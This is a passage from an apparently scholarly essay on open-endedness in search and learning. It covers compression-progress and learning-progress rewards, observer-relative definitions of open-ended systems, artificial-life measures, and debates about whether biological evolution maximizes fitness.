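Both programs must describe the same history, since otherwise the reward would also depend on how much the agent had seen in the meantime. Suppose the agent needs 10,000 bits to describe its history and then discovers that one stretch of 3,000 bits is a 100-bit pattern repeated 30 times. If the new description takes 7,200 bits, the agent gets a reward of 2,800 bits, and it can't get that reward again from the same pattern.

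Schmidhuber's compression-progress drive rewards an agent for shortening its description of what it observes. An agent in a perfectly predictable dark room soon has a very short description and can't shorten it much further. An agent watching random static can't shorten its description at all, so neither agent earns a lasting reward. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting while that description is getting shorter.

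He also applies the principle to physics, music and jokes. Newton's law of gravity is a good example because a short formula replaces long records of falling objects. For music and jokes he offers little more than anecdotes, and he proposes experiments in which people would report whether their enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest.

### Performance with and without noise

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) presents a recent version of the learning-progress reward. One network predicts what the agent will see next, and a second estimates what the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the log of the estimated old error minus the log of the actual new error.

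They prove, for a simple model of noise, that this reward is at least a constant times the information gain, which measures how much new data change the learner's beliefs. A large reward could still go with a small gain, so this lower bound doesn't establish their claim that the two rise together.

In a simulated maze with 2,176 places, the agent reached 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when random photographs filled its view whenever it stood idle. None of the methods compared with it did better in either case. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered observations reached 1,276 places, slightly more than the agent's roughly 1,269.

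The downside of robustness was clearer in MountainCar, a standard control problem in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. The table shows the share of positions and speeds that three of the methods covered.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error about things the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

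The progress method's coverage fell by far the least when Hou and colleagues added noise, but without noise it covered less than either of the other two methods. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is uncertain, because each figure averages five runs and the progress method's runs varied by almost 15 points. So a progress reward avoids noise, as the theory predicts, but a designer who knows that a domain has no noise may do better with another method.

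### A language-model agent with 25,000 goals

Measuring progress gets expensive when there are many tasks, because the program has to keep testing itself on all of them. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, let a language model estimate its own progress instead. They define learning progress on a goal *g* as the gain in the probability of success from *k* more episodes of training:

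*LP*(*g*) = *P*_(*t*+*k*)(*g*) − *P*_*t*(*g*).

Nobody can measure that in advance, so they substitute past progress. A second copy of the agent's language model learns to predict the chance of success from the wording of a goal. MAGELLAN then compares its current estimate with an older one:

*ALP*(*g*) = |*C*_*t*(*g*) − *C*_(*t*−*N*)(*g*)|.

The bars take the absolute value of learning progress, so a goal also gets attention when the agent is forgetting how to reach it. The estimates depend on how a goal is worded, so practice with one plant changes the estimate for similar plants.

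The test world, Little-Zoo, is a text game in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants with water, and feeds plants to herbivores and herbivores to carnivores. Gaven and colleagues drew 25,000 goals, of which 80 percent were impossible, for instance because the scene lacked water. Only 0.1 percent, or about 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore. They trained a small language model eight times with each method, for 500,000 episodes each time. The model reached a success rate of at least 90 percent on every kind of goal with MAGELLAN, but not when it chose goals at random or tracked progress on each goal separately. It learned even faster when the researchers grouped the goals by hand, since it could then discard all the impossible goals at once.

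Another test replaced all the goals partway through training. If the agent was improving on carnivore goals at the time, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals and did better than tracking each goal separately. It had no such advantage if the agent had stopped improving on everything. When progress is zero everywhere, the measure can't distinguish a goal the agent is about to learn from one it will never reach, so the agent has to find the next learnable goal by chance.

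Using the absolute value could also make noise count as progress again. Suppose an agent reaches some goal by luck half the time, and a program compares its success rates over two separate sets of 25 attempts. The signed difference averages zero, but the absolute difference averages about 0.11, which is more than the melody earned in most blocks. MAGELLAN's learned estimates may smooth out much of this noise, but experiments in Little-Zoo couldn't test this because its impossible goals always fail. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalizing from their small models and controlled test world to open-ended learning in the real world.

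### Past progress and future progress

MAGELLAN has to assume that past progress predicts future progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's May 2026 paper examines when that is true. They point out that measures of progress describe what a learner has gained once training is done, but a self-improving system has to decide where to direct its effort before the result is available. They therefore define interestingness as *expected* compression progress.

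They treat the learner's present knowledge and a new object together as one string *x* of *n* bits. A description of *x* has two parts, a model that captures its regularities and the remaining details. As the learner tries larger models, the total description sometimes gets suddenly shorter, which corresponds to a discovery. Suppose the learner has tried models of up to *t* bits, and the last discovery came with a model of *m* bits. The stagnation length is *t* − *m*, and the probability that a further discovery is still to come is

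*P* = 2^(−(*t* − *m*) + O(log *n*)).

Each additional bit without a discovery therefore halves the chance of another discovery. The size and number of earlier discoveries hardly affect that chance. This conflicts with the common practice, used in MAGELLAN and similar systems, of favoring the tasks with the largest recent gains.

Assigning probabilities to strings requires an assumption about which strings the world contains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three such assumptions. Under the length prior, short strings are likely, as if strings were typed at random. Under the algorithmic prior, strings with short programs are likely, as if the programs were typed at random. The speed prior also penalizes programs that run for a long time.

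The halving rule holds under both the length prior and the algorithmic prior, but the two give different estimates of how much is left to find. Suppose the best description so far takes 1,000 bits and the learner has tried models of up to 200 bits. If a further discovery exists, its predicted saving is about 2 bits under the length prior and about 400 under the algorithmic prior. A further discovery is also about 800 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior. Under the speed prior, the chance of any further discovery is close to zero.

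The result is hard to use. The term O(log *n*) permits an error factor that grows as a power of *n*. For a string of a million bits, the formula could easily be wrong by a factor of a million, so it is informative only after a long stagnation. Also, *t* counts bits of model size, and converting it to running time requires the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that a halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. An agent therefore can't use the theorem to decide how many hours without progress justify giving up.

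Herrmann and Schmidhuber looked for the same pattern at realistic running times. They ran all short programs for up to 100,000 steps each in three very different systems that can in principle compute anything: about 120 million 2-tag systems, which rewrite strings by simple rules, 34 million starting patterns of the cellular automaton Rule 110, and 2.3 billion programs in the minimal language Brainfuck. For every output that several programs produced, they recorded how the length of the shortest known program fell as the time limit rose. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average. The speed prior was less pessimistic than in the theory.

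This is good evidence about the outputs of short programs. But no agent used the rule to choose what to learn, and skills or scientific data may behave differently. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect that in biology or the weather, where each discovery seems to open up new puzzles, a long record of steady progress should matter more than how recent the progress is. They don't yet have a prior that captures such a world.

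### How much the formula leaves open

The same formula gives different rewards to different learners. A short program can generate the digits of π, but a learner that only counts how often each digit occurs will find no pattern in them, so they will be as unrewarding to it as static. A progress reward keeps a weak learner from wasting time on things it can't learn, but it also steers it away from things a slightly better learner could learn.

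The designer still supplies the tasks. Oudeyer and colleagues built the three frequency ranges, and Gaven and colleagues wrote MAGELLAN's goals and the tests for success. Gaven and colleagues also state a final aim of maximizing average success over all the goals, so learning progress in MAGELLAN determines the order of practice within an ordinary objective-based search.

The time window for measuring progress matters because many skills improve only after a long plateau. If a robot fails 200 times before it improves, comparing its performance with that of 15 attempts earlier shows no progress during those 200 attempts. A longer window doesn't help before the first success, and it makes the robot slower to detect that it has stopped learning.

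Compression progress also depends on the description language. As with environments written as code, switching to another universal language can change the length of the shortest description by up to a constant *c*. The reward is a difference between two such lengths, so it can shift by up to 2*c*. If *c* is 500 bits, a discovery that saves 60 bits in one language may save none in another, perhaps because the second language already had the regularity built in. The constant is negligible only when total progress is much larger than *c*, but the agent has to choose its next action without waiting for that much progress to accumulate.

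Even with a good learner and a suitable window, the formula may reward trivia more than a hard subject. Suppose there is an endless supply of small puzzles, and 15 attempts at each lower the error by 0.10, while 15 attempts at the hard subject lower it by 0.01. Over 750 attempts, the puzzles yield a total reward of 5 and the hard subject yields 0.5, so a longer horizon doesn't change which is rewarded more. OMNI adds a language model to learning progress for this reason. Compression progress partly avoids the problem. If the puzzles share a rule, the learner saves bits when it discovers the rule, and later puzzles add little reward because it can already describe them briefly. But it would still be rewarded for learning thousands of unrelated trivial regularities.

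### An admitted objective without a target

On one reading, the objective here is stated openly. Schmidhuber writes that his framework "essentially specifies the objectives of a curious or creative system" and leaves open how to achieve them. Oudeyer and colleagues compare their reward to the drive to maintain a level of food or warmth, and say that the robot's goal is to maximize that reward. A critic can fairly conclude that the search has a fixed objective, and that its inventors have said so since the 1990s.

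On the other reading, the formula is a score without a target. The reward *r*(*x*, *L*) depends on the learner's current state *L*, just as a novelty score depends on the archive. Learning about *x* uses up the reward for *x*, so the search can't settle there. The two readings are compatible. Lehman and Stanley's complaint was about targets, so it mostly doesn't apply to progress rewards.

By the three tests, the formula is fixed before the run, as are the window, the learning algorithm and usually the tasks. No one could name a favored region from the formula alone, but someone who also knew the learner and the tasks could often predict the order of learning, as with the lamp and the melody. Replacing the learner would be a good way to check such a prediction. The reward therefore biases the search toward whatever this learner can learn quickly.

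With a signed measure of learning progress, the total reward from a fixed set of tasks is limited. The progress on each task in the table adds up to the first error minus the last, which is 0.38 for the lamp and 0.42 for the melody. No choice of practice could earn more than 0.40 on the lamp or 0.48 on the melody. Similarly, compression progress on a fixed history can't exceed the length of the original description. An absolute measure like MAGELLAN's has no such limit, because an agent could keep earning reward by forgetting a skill and learning it again. With a signed measure, the reward can continue indefinitely only if there are always new regularities to learn and the learner can still absorb them. A network of fixed size may stop improving long before there are no patterns left to learn.

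## Definitions that depend on an observer

Learning progress depends on the learner, so the same task can be rewarding for one program and useless for another. Hughes and colleagues similarly define a whole system as open-ended only from the perspective of an observer who watches what it produces and tries to predict what comes next. Whether a search has run out of novelty then depends partly on the observer, and a critic can ask whose interests the definition reflects.

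### Novel and learnable

The system produces a sequence of *artifacts* *X*₁, *X*₂, …, such as aircraft designs, research papers or trained agents. After seeing the first *t* of them, the observer has a statistical model that predicts the later ones. The loss *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) measures how badly this model predicts artifact *T*. The system is open-ended for this observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

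Novelty means that, for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T′* > *T* with

E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T′*)] > E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)],

where E is the average over any randomness in the system. If the observer stops learning at time *t*, there is always a less predictable artifact further ahead.

Learnability means that, for every *T* and all *t* < *t′* < *T*,

E[*ℓ*(*t′*, *T*)] < E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)].

The condition requires that seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. This is strict, since a single uninformative artifact breaks it. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version in which the observer's prediction loss may occasionally fail to fall.

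Suppose a system counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the observer expects every future number to equal the last one seen. If the loss is squared error, then after seeing four numbers the observer has a loss of 36 on the tenth number and 256 on the twentieth. After seeing eight numbers, the observer has losses of 4 and 144. The loss is larger for numbers further ahead and shrinks as the observer sees more of the sequence, so counting is open-ended for this observer. An observer who has worked out the rule has zero loss on every number and finds nothing novel.

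The observer's limits can also end a system's open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty. Once her memory is full, she starts to forget earlier articles, and without the definition of a derivative she can't follow the article on the chain rule. The articles are then no longer learnable for her, although plenty remain.

### Two noisy televisions and a coin

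Hughes and colleagues test the definition on two noisy televisions. The first shows uniform random noise. The observer can learn the noise's distribution, and once its model matches that distribution, nothing novel is left. By the formula, this television fails even sooner, because every future frame comes from the same distribution, so the expected loss is the same for the next frame as for the thousandth.

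A remote control regularly switches the second television to a new channel with an arbitrary distribution. The observer may experience novelty at each switch, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable. If the remote always chooses channels in the same random way, the expected loss also stops rising after the first switch. Neither television is open-ended, as one would hope. Hughes and colleagues use the first television to argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended either, for any observer who can model the dataset.

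A system with a finite set of artifacts is harder to exclude. If the system has no randomness and the observer makes the same prediction for every future date, *n* artifacts can give at most *n* different losses, so the loss can't keep rising. But in a random system, the *expected* loss can rise forever in smaller and smaller steps.

In one example, a coin lands tails on toss *T* with probability *T*/(2*T* + 2), which is 25 percent on the first toss, 45 percent on the ninth and 49.5 percent on the ninety-ninth. The observer always knows the current probability but expects it to stay the same. The loss is logarithmic, so an outcome to which the observer gave probability *p* has a loss of −log₂ *p* bits.

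| Tosses seen | Loss for toss 4 | Loss for toss 9 | Loss for toss 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.049 | 1.128 | 1.200 |
| 4 | – | 1.000 | 1.027 |
| 9 | – | – | 1.006 |

The loss rises along each row and falls down each column, as it would in a table of any size. A two-sided coin therefore meets both conditions forever, even though the loss in the first row never exceeds 1.21 bits. Requiring the loss to grow without limit would exclude the coin but not counting.

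### A loss chosen in advance, and AlphaGo

Hughes and colleagues say that the observer's choice of loss represents interest, which the formulas don't mention, so the interesting parts of an artifact are the ones the observer has decided are useful to learn about. For example, a research student who follows another lab's papers may ignore the font but study the methods closely.

The definition also requires the observer to fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could throw away the system's artifacts, invent novel, learnable ones, and credit the system with them. The rule is sensible, but it makes the definition depend on a standard of interest that stays the same for the whole run.

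Their first example of an open-ended system has an explicit objective. AlphaGo is the program that reached superhuman level at the board game Go, partly by playing against itself, and the artifacts are the strategies it produced during training. Experts find these strategies novel because they include winning moves that professionals would rarely play. They also seem learnable, since people who study AlphaGo's play improve their results against it. Yet further training keeps producing strategies that beat people who have studied the earlier ones. (Better play is only indirect evidence of learnability, which the formula defines by prediction.)

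AlphaGo's objective, winning at Go, never changed. The definition therefore conflicts with the common description of open-endedness as invention without a fixed objective, which *Hyperagents* also uses. AlphaGo's training kept going because its opponent improved along with it, like the players in the pool described earlier. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method that uses an explicit measure of regret to train agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, and argues in its appendix that the method also meets Hughes and colleagues' definition.

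But the supply of new Go strategies is finite. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 (about 10^172) arrangements. Hughes and colleagues call a system *finitely* open-ended if it meets the conditions only up to some time horizon, as they think AdA did for about a month. The horizon again depends on the observer. An oracle who knew perfect play, and judged strategies by their results against it, would never find a strategy novel. An average player would find the program novel early in training, but at some point could no longer learn from it.

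Being open-ended also doesn't mean exploring everything. Researchers later found simple strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and amateurs could learn them.

### Newness as the observer sees it

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) had already given a simpler definition. A process is open-ended for an observer if, however long it has run, it will later produce something that observer considers new. The observer can be a person or an algorithm with its own measure of novelty.

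This definition excludes the coin, because a process that always has another new item to come cannot be limited to a finite set. But it includes counting, as Sigaud and colleagues point out. It also includes an agent that aims for ever higher speeds, approaching its maximum without reaching it. They suggest that observers could demand substantially or interestingly new items, or that the process could be required to produce new *kinds* of goal as well as new goals. They admit that the new kinds could be trivial too.

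Hughes and colleagues present their definition as more precise because it specifies what "new" means and rules out white noise. That is fair, but the coin example shows that this precision has a drawback. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) also defines open-endedness relative to an individual, but requires something new at every step. Under its definition, a process is open-ended for a person if the set of propositions available to her always gains a member from one time to the next.

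All these definitions refer to an unlimited future, so no experiment can confirm that a system meets them. Sigaud and colleagues propose counting the new goals an agent masters and extrapolating. They consider the agent open-ended if the count keeps growing, even logarithmically, but not if it levels off. This test has the same weakness as POET's ANNECS count, because either count may still be rising toward a ceiling when a run stops.

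Another worry is that if open-endedness depends on an observer, no one can make objective claims about it. Hughes and colleagues link this worry to a 2016 talk by Stanley and Soros on subjectivity. They reply that researchers can measure open-endedness once they fix the observer, for example by testing how well people predict the system. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if reasonable prediction approximates Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every program that could have produced the data and favors short ones.

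Such agreement might be unwelcome. A Solomonoff observer would eventually predict almost perfectly any program that has no randomness and takes no outside input, because the program itself is one of the possibilities it considers. Much of the software that people find open-ended would then seem so because their ability to predict it is limited.

### Measuring without a judge

Researchers in artificial life have tried to measure open-endedness without asking anyone what is interesting. The best-known attempt is the evolutionary activity statistics that Mark Bedau and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), these statistics measure adaptation by tracking how long chosen elements of a population, called components, persist.

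In the simplest form, a component such as a gene gets a point for each time step it exists. Many useless genes survive for a while by luck. One remedy is to run a *shadow* population in which selection has no effect. If no gene in the shadow run lasts more than 40 steps, a gene that lasts 300 in the real run is probably useful. Evolution looks open-ended if genes keep passing the 40-step threshold.

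This kind of test doesn't require anyone to find the genes interesting, but someone still has to decide what counts as a component and treat persistence as the sign of value. These choices resemble the choice of a behavior description in novelty search. The artificial world Geb passed such a test, even though it produced far less variety than nature.

*On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2023) argues that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point, because an open-ended system will eventually behave in ways that its current model, and any measure based on that model, doesn't capture. Stepney and Hickinbotham applied several measures to eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which replicating molecules compete with parasites. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues,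 2024) explains that the analysis began with general activity measures and then needed new ones designed for particular innovations.

This is a good objection to any fixed list of features. It applies less directly to Hughes and colleagues' definition, because the observer's model can change while the loss stays fixed. But if the loss covers only a creature's appearance, the observer will miss a change in how it reproduces. Channon and colleagues report considerable agreement about the hallmarks of open-ended evolution, such as continuing adaptive novelty and growing complexity. Researchers agree much less about how to measure open-ended evolution, and *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) notes a lack of consensus on a standard.

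*The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) describes how Arend Hintze challenged such criteria in 2019 with a deliberately simple system. Agents start at the center of a grid and follow genomes made of three commands: left, right and forward. Each agent earns points for the squares it crosses, and a square is worth less the more agents have crossed it. Hintze measured complexity by the compressed size of a genome and diversity by how much genomes from separate runs differed. Both grew exponentially. He claimed that the system met all the requirements that several earlier publications had set for open-ended evolution, though he found its behavior underwhelming. He concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity.

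Compressed size doesn't distinguish organization from noise. A random string of 1,000 of these commands needs at least about 198 bytes, and a string of 2,000 needs twice as much, whether or not the paths are interesting.

Taylor says that Hintze misread his requirements and that the system doesn't meet them. He also objects that the scoring function is fixed and outside the agents' control. Only its input changes, as the other agents take different paths. The commands always mean the same thing, so the system can explore new paths but can't discover new kinds of action. Novelty search also has a fixed scoring rule with changing input, so Taylor's criticism applies to much of it too.

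A person watching Hintze's agents would probably soon stop finding their paths novel, so an observer can reject a trivial system that passes the counts. But the verdict depends on what the observer cares about, and the counts were meant to avoid that dependence.

### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals differ on whether anything in an open-ended system can stay fixed. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) keeps most of Hughes and colleagues' definition, but separates the observer's changing knowledge from the fixed loss. It also includes the observer's randomness in the average.

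*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution* defines open-endedness without an observer. A system is open-ended if it keeps generating novel structures or behaviors without settling into a fixed or repeating state. By this standard, a finite system with no randomness or outside input can't be open-ended forever. For example, such a network of 20 on-off switches has 1,048,576 possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there.

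*A Matter of Time* (2026) tests for syntactic open-endedness, meaning novelty that continues to exceed what a fixed finite description can generate. If a program's own code counts as that description, the program can pass only with outside help. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by argument. It claims that open-ended intelligence can't be reduced to optimization within a fixed space of representations, and that no single finite system can be an unlimited source of novelty, so any unlimited novelty must come from outside the individual. This supports the critics, but the paper assumes much of its conclusion by requiring each stage of an open-ended system to introduce distinctions that couldn't be derived from the previous stage.

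*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* goes the other way and builds a fixed reward into the definition. Its objection to Hughes and colleagues is that an agent could produce novel, learnable strategies forever without getting better at anything. It therefore asks how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward. Let *θ* stand for the unknown facts about the environment and *A* for the agent's action. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level *ρ* is

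*B_ρ* = the smallest mutual information I(*θ*; *A*) among actions whose expected reward is at least *ρ*.

Mutual information measures how much the choice of action reflects the facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its rewards, averaged over the run so far, grow in proportion to time.

If an environment has a finite number *n* of actions, the bit-equivalent can't exceed log *n*, so the environment isn't open-ended however long the agent learns. Having infinitely many actions isn't enough to make it open-ended either. If their rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, the average bit-equivalent after *T* steps is at most log *T*.

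The paper's open-ended example is like an endless row of switches. Each switch, when on, adds an unknown amount to the reward, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Only about 16 percent of switches help, so an agent that knows nothing about them does best to leave them all off. It can expect to gain about 0.083 for each switch whose value it learns exactly. An agent restricted to the first *M* switches can use at most *M* bits, much as a fixed encoding limits a search. An agent that gradually considers more switches can keep improving, but in the paper's version the designer has to decide when to add them.

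The environment remains open-ended even if the reward is only 0 or 1, with the switches determining the chance of a 1. Learning therefore doesn't have to stop here just because the reward is fixed and bounded. But the gains become tiny. The chance of a 1 is 99.3 percent when the switches add up to 5 and 99.995 percent when they add up to 10. By this definition, an environment can be open-ended even if an agent has to learn more and more for almost no improvement.

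### Watching and selecting

A critic could say that accepting an observer-based definition means accepting the hidden-objective critique. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system can be open-ended only once someone has chosen a loss, and that choice fixes what counts as interesting before the run begins. The system then qualifies only if it keeps producing things that are interesting by that person's standard.

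The reply is that the observer's standard can't be the objective that guides the search, because the observer's verdict can change while the search stays exactly the same. Hughes and colleagues require that the observer can't intervene in the system. AlphaGo's training is therefore the same whether an expert, a beginner or an oracle is watching, although they reach different verdicts on whether it is open-ended.

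This reply is convincing for a single run, but researchers rarely do only one. If a lab builds 20 systems, watches them and develops the one its staff find most open-ended, the staff have selected among systems according to their own interests, even though they never interfered with a run. Hughes and colleagues say their definition could help people search for open-ended systems, and that search would use the observer's loss as a selection criterion.

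The observer can also become part of the system. Hughes and colleagues call an observer a *proxy observer* if its feedback improves the system it watches. They suggest that a language model could act as a proxy for a human observer, as OMNI's judge does. CLIP does something similar in ASAL. Rewarding learning progress is close to rewarding the fall in loss that the learnability condition requires. AlphaGo can be seen as its own proxy observer, since it trains against its own strategies.

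Once an observer's score affects selection, the same three tests apply to it as to any other part of a search. Suppose a program prints numbers, and an observer always predicts that the last number will repeat. The program is rewarded for both the observer's surprise and its later improvement. Counting in steps of 1,000 makes both a million times larger than counting in ones does, so the search will move toward ever larger steps. Both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions will continue to hold for this observer, though a person would have lost interest after a few numbers. The observer's standard is fixed and favors large numbers, a region that anyone could name beforehand. This standard is a bias if the numbers have no upper limit, but it becomes a hidden objective in the full sense if the program stores them in 64 bits, which limits them to about 1.8 × 10^19.

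AlphaGo avoids this failure because the rules of Go decide who wins, whatever the program predicts. Most domains have no such rules. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether a search can optimize directly for open-endedness. A direct check would be to let a proxy observer guide the search and ask people who had no part in it to predict the results. If the proxy's losses still meet both conditions but the people can easily predict the results, the search is optimizing for the proxy and is no longer open-ended for them.

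## Whether biological evolution has an objective

Biological evolution has produced bacteria, oak trees and people, although nobody wrote its rules or scores its products. Lehman and Stanley treat it as the most prominent example of search without a fixed objective. They argue that it isn't a search for any final organism or any set of points in the space of organisms. If evolution does have a hidden objective, novelty search loses its best precedent. But that objective would have driven invention for billions of years, so it would hardly be the kind that makes a search stall.

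### Reproduction as the goal

Reproduction is the obvious candidate for evolution's objective. Lehman and Stanley object that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single cells, so what looks like progress is a step away from the supposed goal. They suggest that most innovation comes from finding new ways of life rather than from reproducing better.

Comparing the reproductive speed of complex species with that of single cells is misleading, because elephants don't compete with bacteria for places in the next generation of elephants. A bacterium can divide within an hour and an elephant takes years to produce a calf, but an elephant that raises more calves than its neighbors will still leave more descendants. The slow reproduction of complex species therefore shows that life as a whole hasn't steadily evolved toward faster reproduction, but it doesn't show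 that selection opposed the steps that led to those species.

Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, defends the view that fitness is the objective. Natural selection preserves heritable traits associated with greater survival and reproduction, so organisms come to look designed to maximize their fitness. He doesn't claim that they succeed, since mutation and chance often work against selection. But biologists can predict what an animal would do if it maximized its fitness, compare this with what it does, and revise their model when the two differ. The objective therefore lets them make predictions, rather than just describe the results afterwards.

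### What fitness measures

Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, says the geneticist Ronald Fisher defined an individual's fitness as its birth rate minus its death rate. A population's average fitness is then its growth rate. But selection depends on differences in fitness, so if every rabbit in a valley has twice as many young as before, no type of rabbit gains on the others.

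*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) defines relative fitness as any number that is enough to predict how one type's share of a population will change over a short time. It applies to only one environment, which includes the other organisms there. Even for two strains in a flask, more than one number fits this definition. Microbiologists use both the difference and the ratio between the strains' numbers of doublings, and these can rank mutants differently. Suppose mutant A doubles 3 times in a day while its ancestor, in the same flask, doubles twice. In another flask, mutant B doubles 6 times while the ancestor doubles 4.5 times. B is fitter by the difference (1.5 against 1), but A is fitter by the ratio (1.5 against 1.33).

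Fitness is therefore a function *w*(*x*, *E*) of a type *x* and its surroundings *E*, including its competitors. A type can lose fitness without changing when its surroundings change. The novelty score *ρ*(*x*, *A*) has the same form.

### Fisher's theorem

According to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so selection's contribution never lowers average fitness. The theorem can therefore easily seem to prove that evolution increases average fitness.

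As Gardner recounts, biologists long took Fisher's fundamental theorem to mean that a population's average fitness always rises, and many rejected the theorem when simple models showed that average fitness can fall. George Price later showed that they had misread it. The theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from selection, and leaves out what Fisher called deterioration of the environment.

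Gardner illustrates this with the spread of selfishness. To put numbers on his example, suppose a fraction *p* of a population is selfish, and offspring behave like their parent. A selfish animal leaves 4 − 2*p* offspring and a cooperative one leaves 3 − 2*p*. Selfish animals always leave one more offspring than cooperative ones, so selfishness spreads, but both kinds leave fewer offspring as it does.

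| Generation | Share of selfish animals | Offspring per selfish animal | Offspring per cooperative animal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 60% | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

If the offspring numbers had stayed at 3 and 2, the larger share of selfish animals would have raised the average from 2.5 to 2.6. This gain of 0.1 is the effect of selection, and it equals the variance in offspring number, 0.25, divided by the average, 2.5. But each animal has 0.2 fewer offspring because more of the animals around it are selfish, so the average falls to 2.4. Eventually all the animals are selfish and leave 2 offspring each, although a population of cooperators would leave 3 each.

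The total change in average fitness is exactly

Δ*w̄* = Σ *wᵢ* Δ*pᵢ* + Σ *pᵢ′* Δ*wᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the fitness of type *i*, *pᵢ* its share of the population, and *pᵢ′* its share one generation later. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* gives an equivalent formula in terms of genes. Fisher's theorem concerns only the sum with Δ*pᵢ*. When a program scores maze robots by their distance from the exit, the other sum is zero, because a robot's score doesn't depend on which other robots exist. Only then does selection push a population up a fixed hill. In nature, the hill changes shape as the population moves.

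Average fitness can also stay constant while selection continues. Grafen models a trait whose best value moves steadily at rate *λ*, perhaps because the climate keeps warming. The population follows but eventually trails the best value by a constant *λτ*/*μ*, where *τ* is larger when selection is weaker and *μ* is larger when mutation supplies more variation. From then on, the fitness gained from selection exactly cancels the fitness lost to the changing environment.

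### Organisms as maximizers

In *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, Paternotte (2020) notes that people who describe evolution as maximizing something may mean that nature does the maximizing or that individual organisms do. The difference matters in a population of selfish animals, where evolution doesn't maximize average fitness but each animal leaves more offspring than it would by cooperating.

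Grafen's case for maximization is about organisms. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, he describes a gulf between biologists who assume that selection produces near-optimal fitness and biologists who think it does not in any useful sense. He tries to bridge it by proving connections between the mathematics of changing gene frequencies and the mathematics of an agent choosing the best available strategy. Roughly, genes spread when their carriers do better than others at the agent's problem, and selection has nothing to act on when all carriers do equally well. In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, Grafen stresses that this kind of maximization does not mean that some quantity must keep rising as a population evolves.

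Organisms don't always appear to maximize their own number of offspring. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more. Full sisters share on average half of their genes by descent, so the helper's genes gain 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and lose 1. In general, selection favors help when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is relatedness, *B* the benefit to the relative and *C* the cost to the helper. Gardner therefore takes the organism's objective to be *inclusive* fitness, which counts an animal's effects on its relatives, weighted by relatedness. The rule predicts which kinds of help should spread, and observations could contradict it. This is a reply to critics who might suspect biologists of changing the quantity until they found one that organisms do maximize.

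The philosophers Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte sympathize with Grafen's project, but in *Adaptation, fitness and the selection-optimality links* (2014) they argue that his results don't quite justify assuming that selection leads organisms to behave adaptively. This is because the results also hold when genetics or development strongly constrains what can evolve. Suppose the fittest animals carry two different versions of a gene. When two such animals mate, only half of their offspring on average carry both versions, so the population can't become entirely the fittest type, even though Grafen's mathematics would still apply to it. Okasha and Paternotte suggest treating his results as an axiomatic theory of what fitness is.

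Sarkar points out in *Formal Darwinism* that when a type's fitness depends on how common it is, selection typically doesn't maximize average fitness, and he finds it implausible that it maximizes anything closely related. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that we can't presume that selection typically produces adaptations, because the models in which it does so rely on restrictive assumptions that don't always hold. Gardner could accept much of this, since he uses maximization as a research method and doesn't expect organisms to be perfect. But that would make fitness an objective in biologists' models of particular traits, and leave open whether evolution as a whole has one.

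### Sixty thousand generations in a flask

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment shows what selection does when people keep the conditions constant. Twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one ancestor, live in flasks at 37°C with a small amount of glucose, which limits their growth. Every day, a researcher moves 1 percent of each culture to fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the team freezes samples that stay alive, so researchers can later make bacteria from different periods compete with each other.

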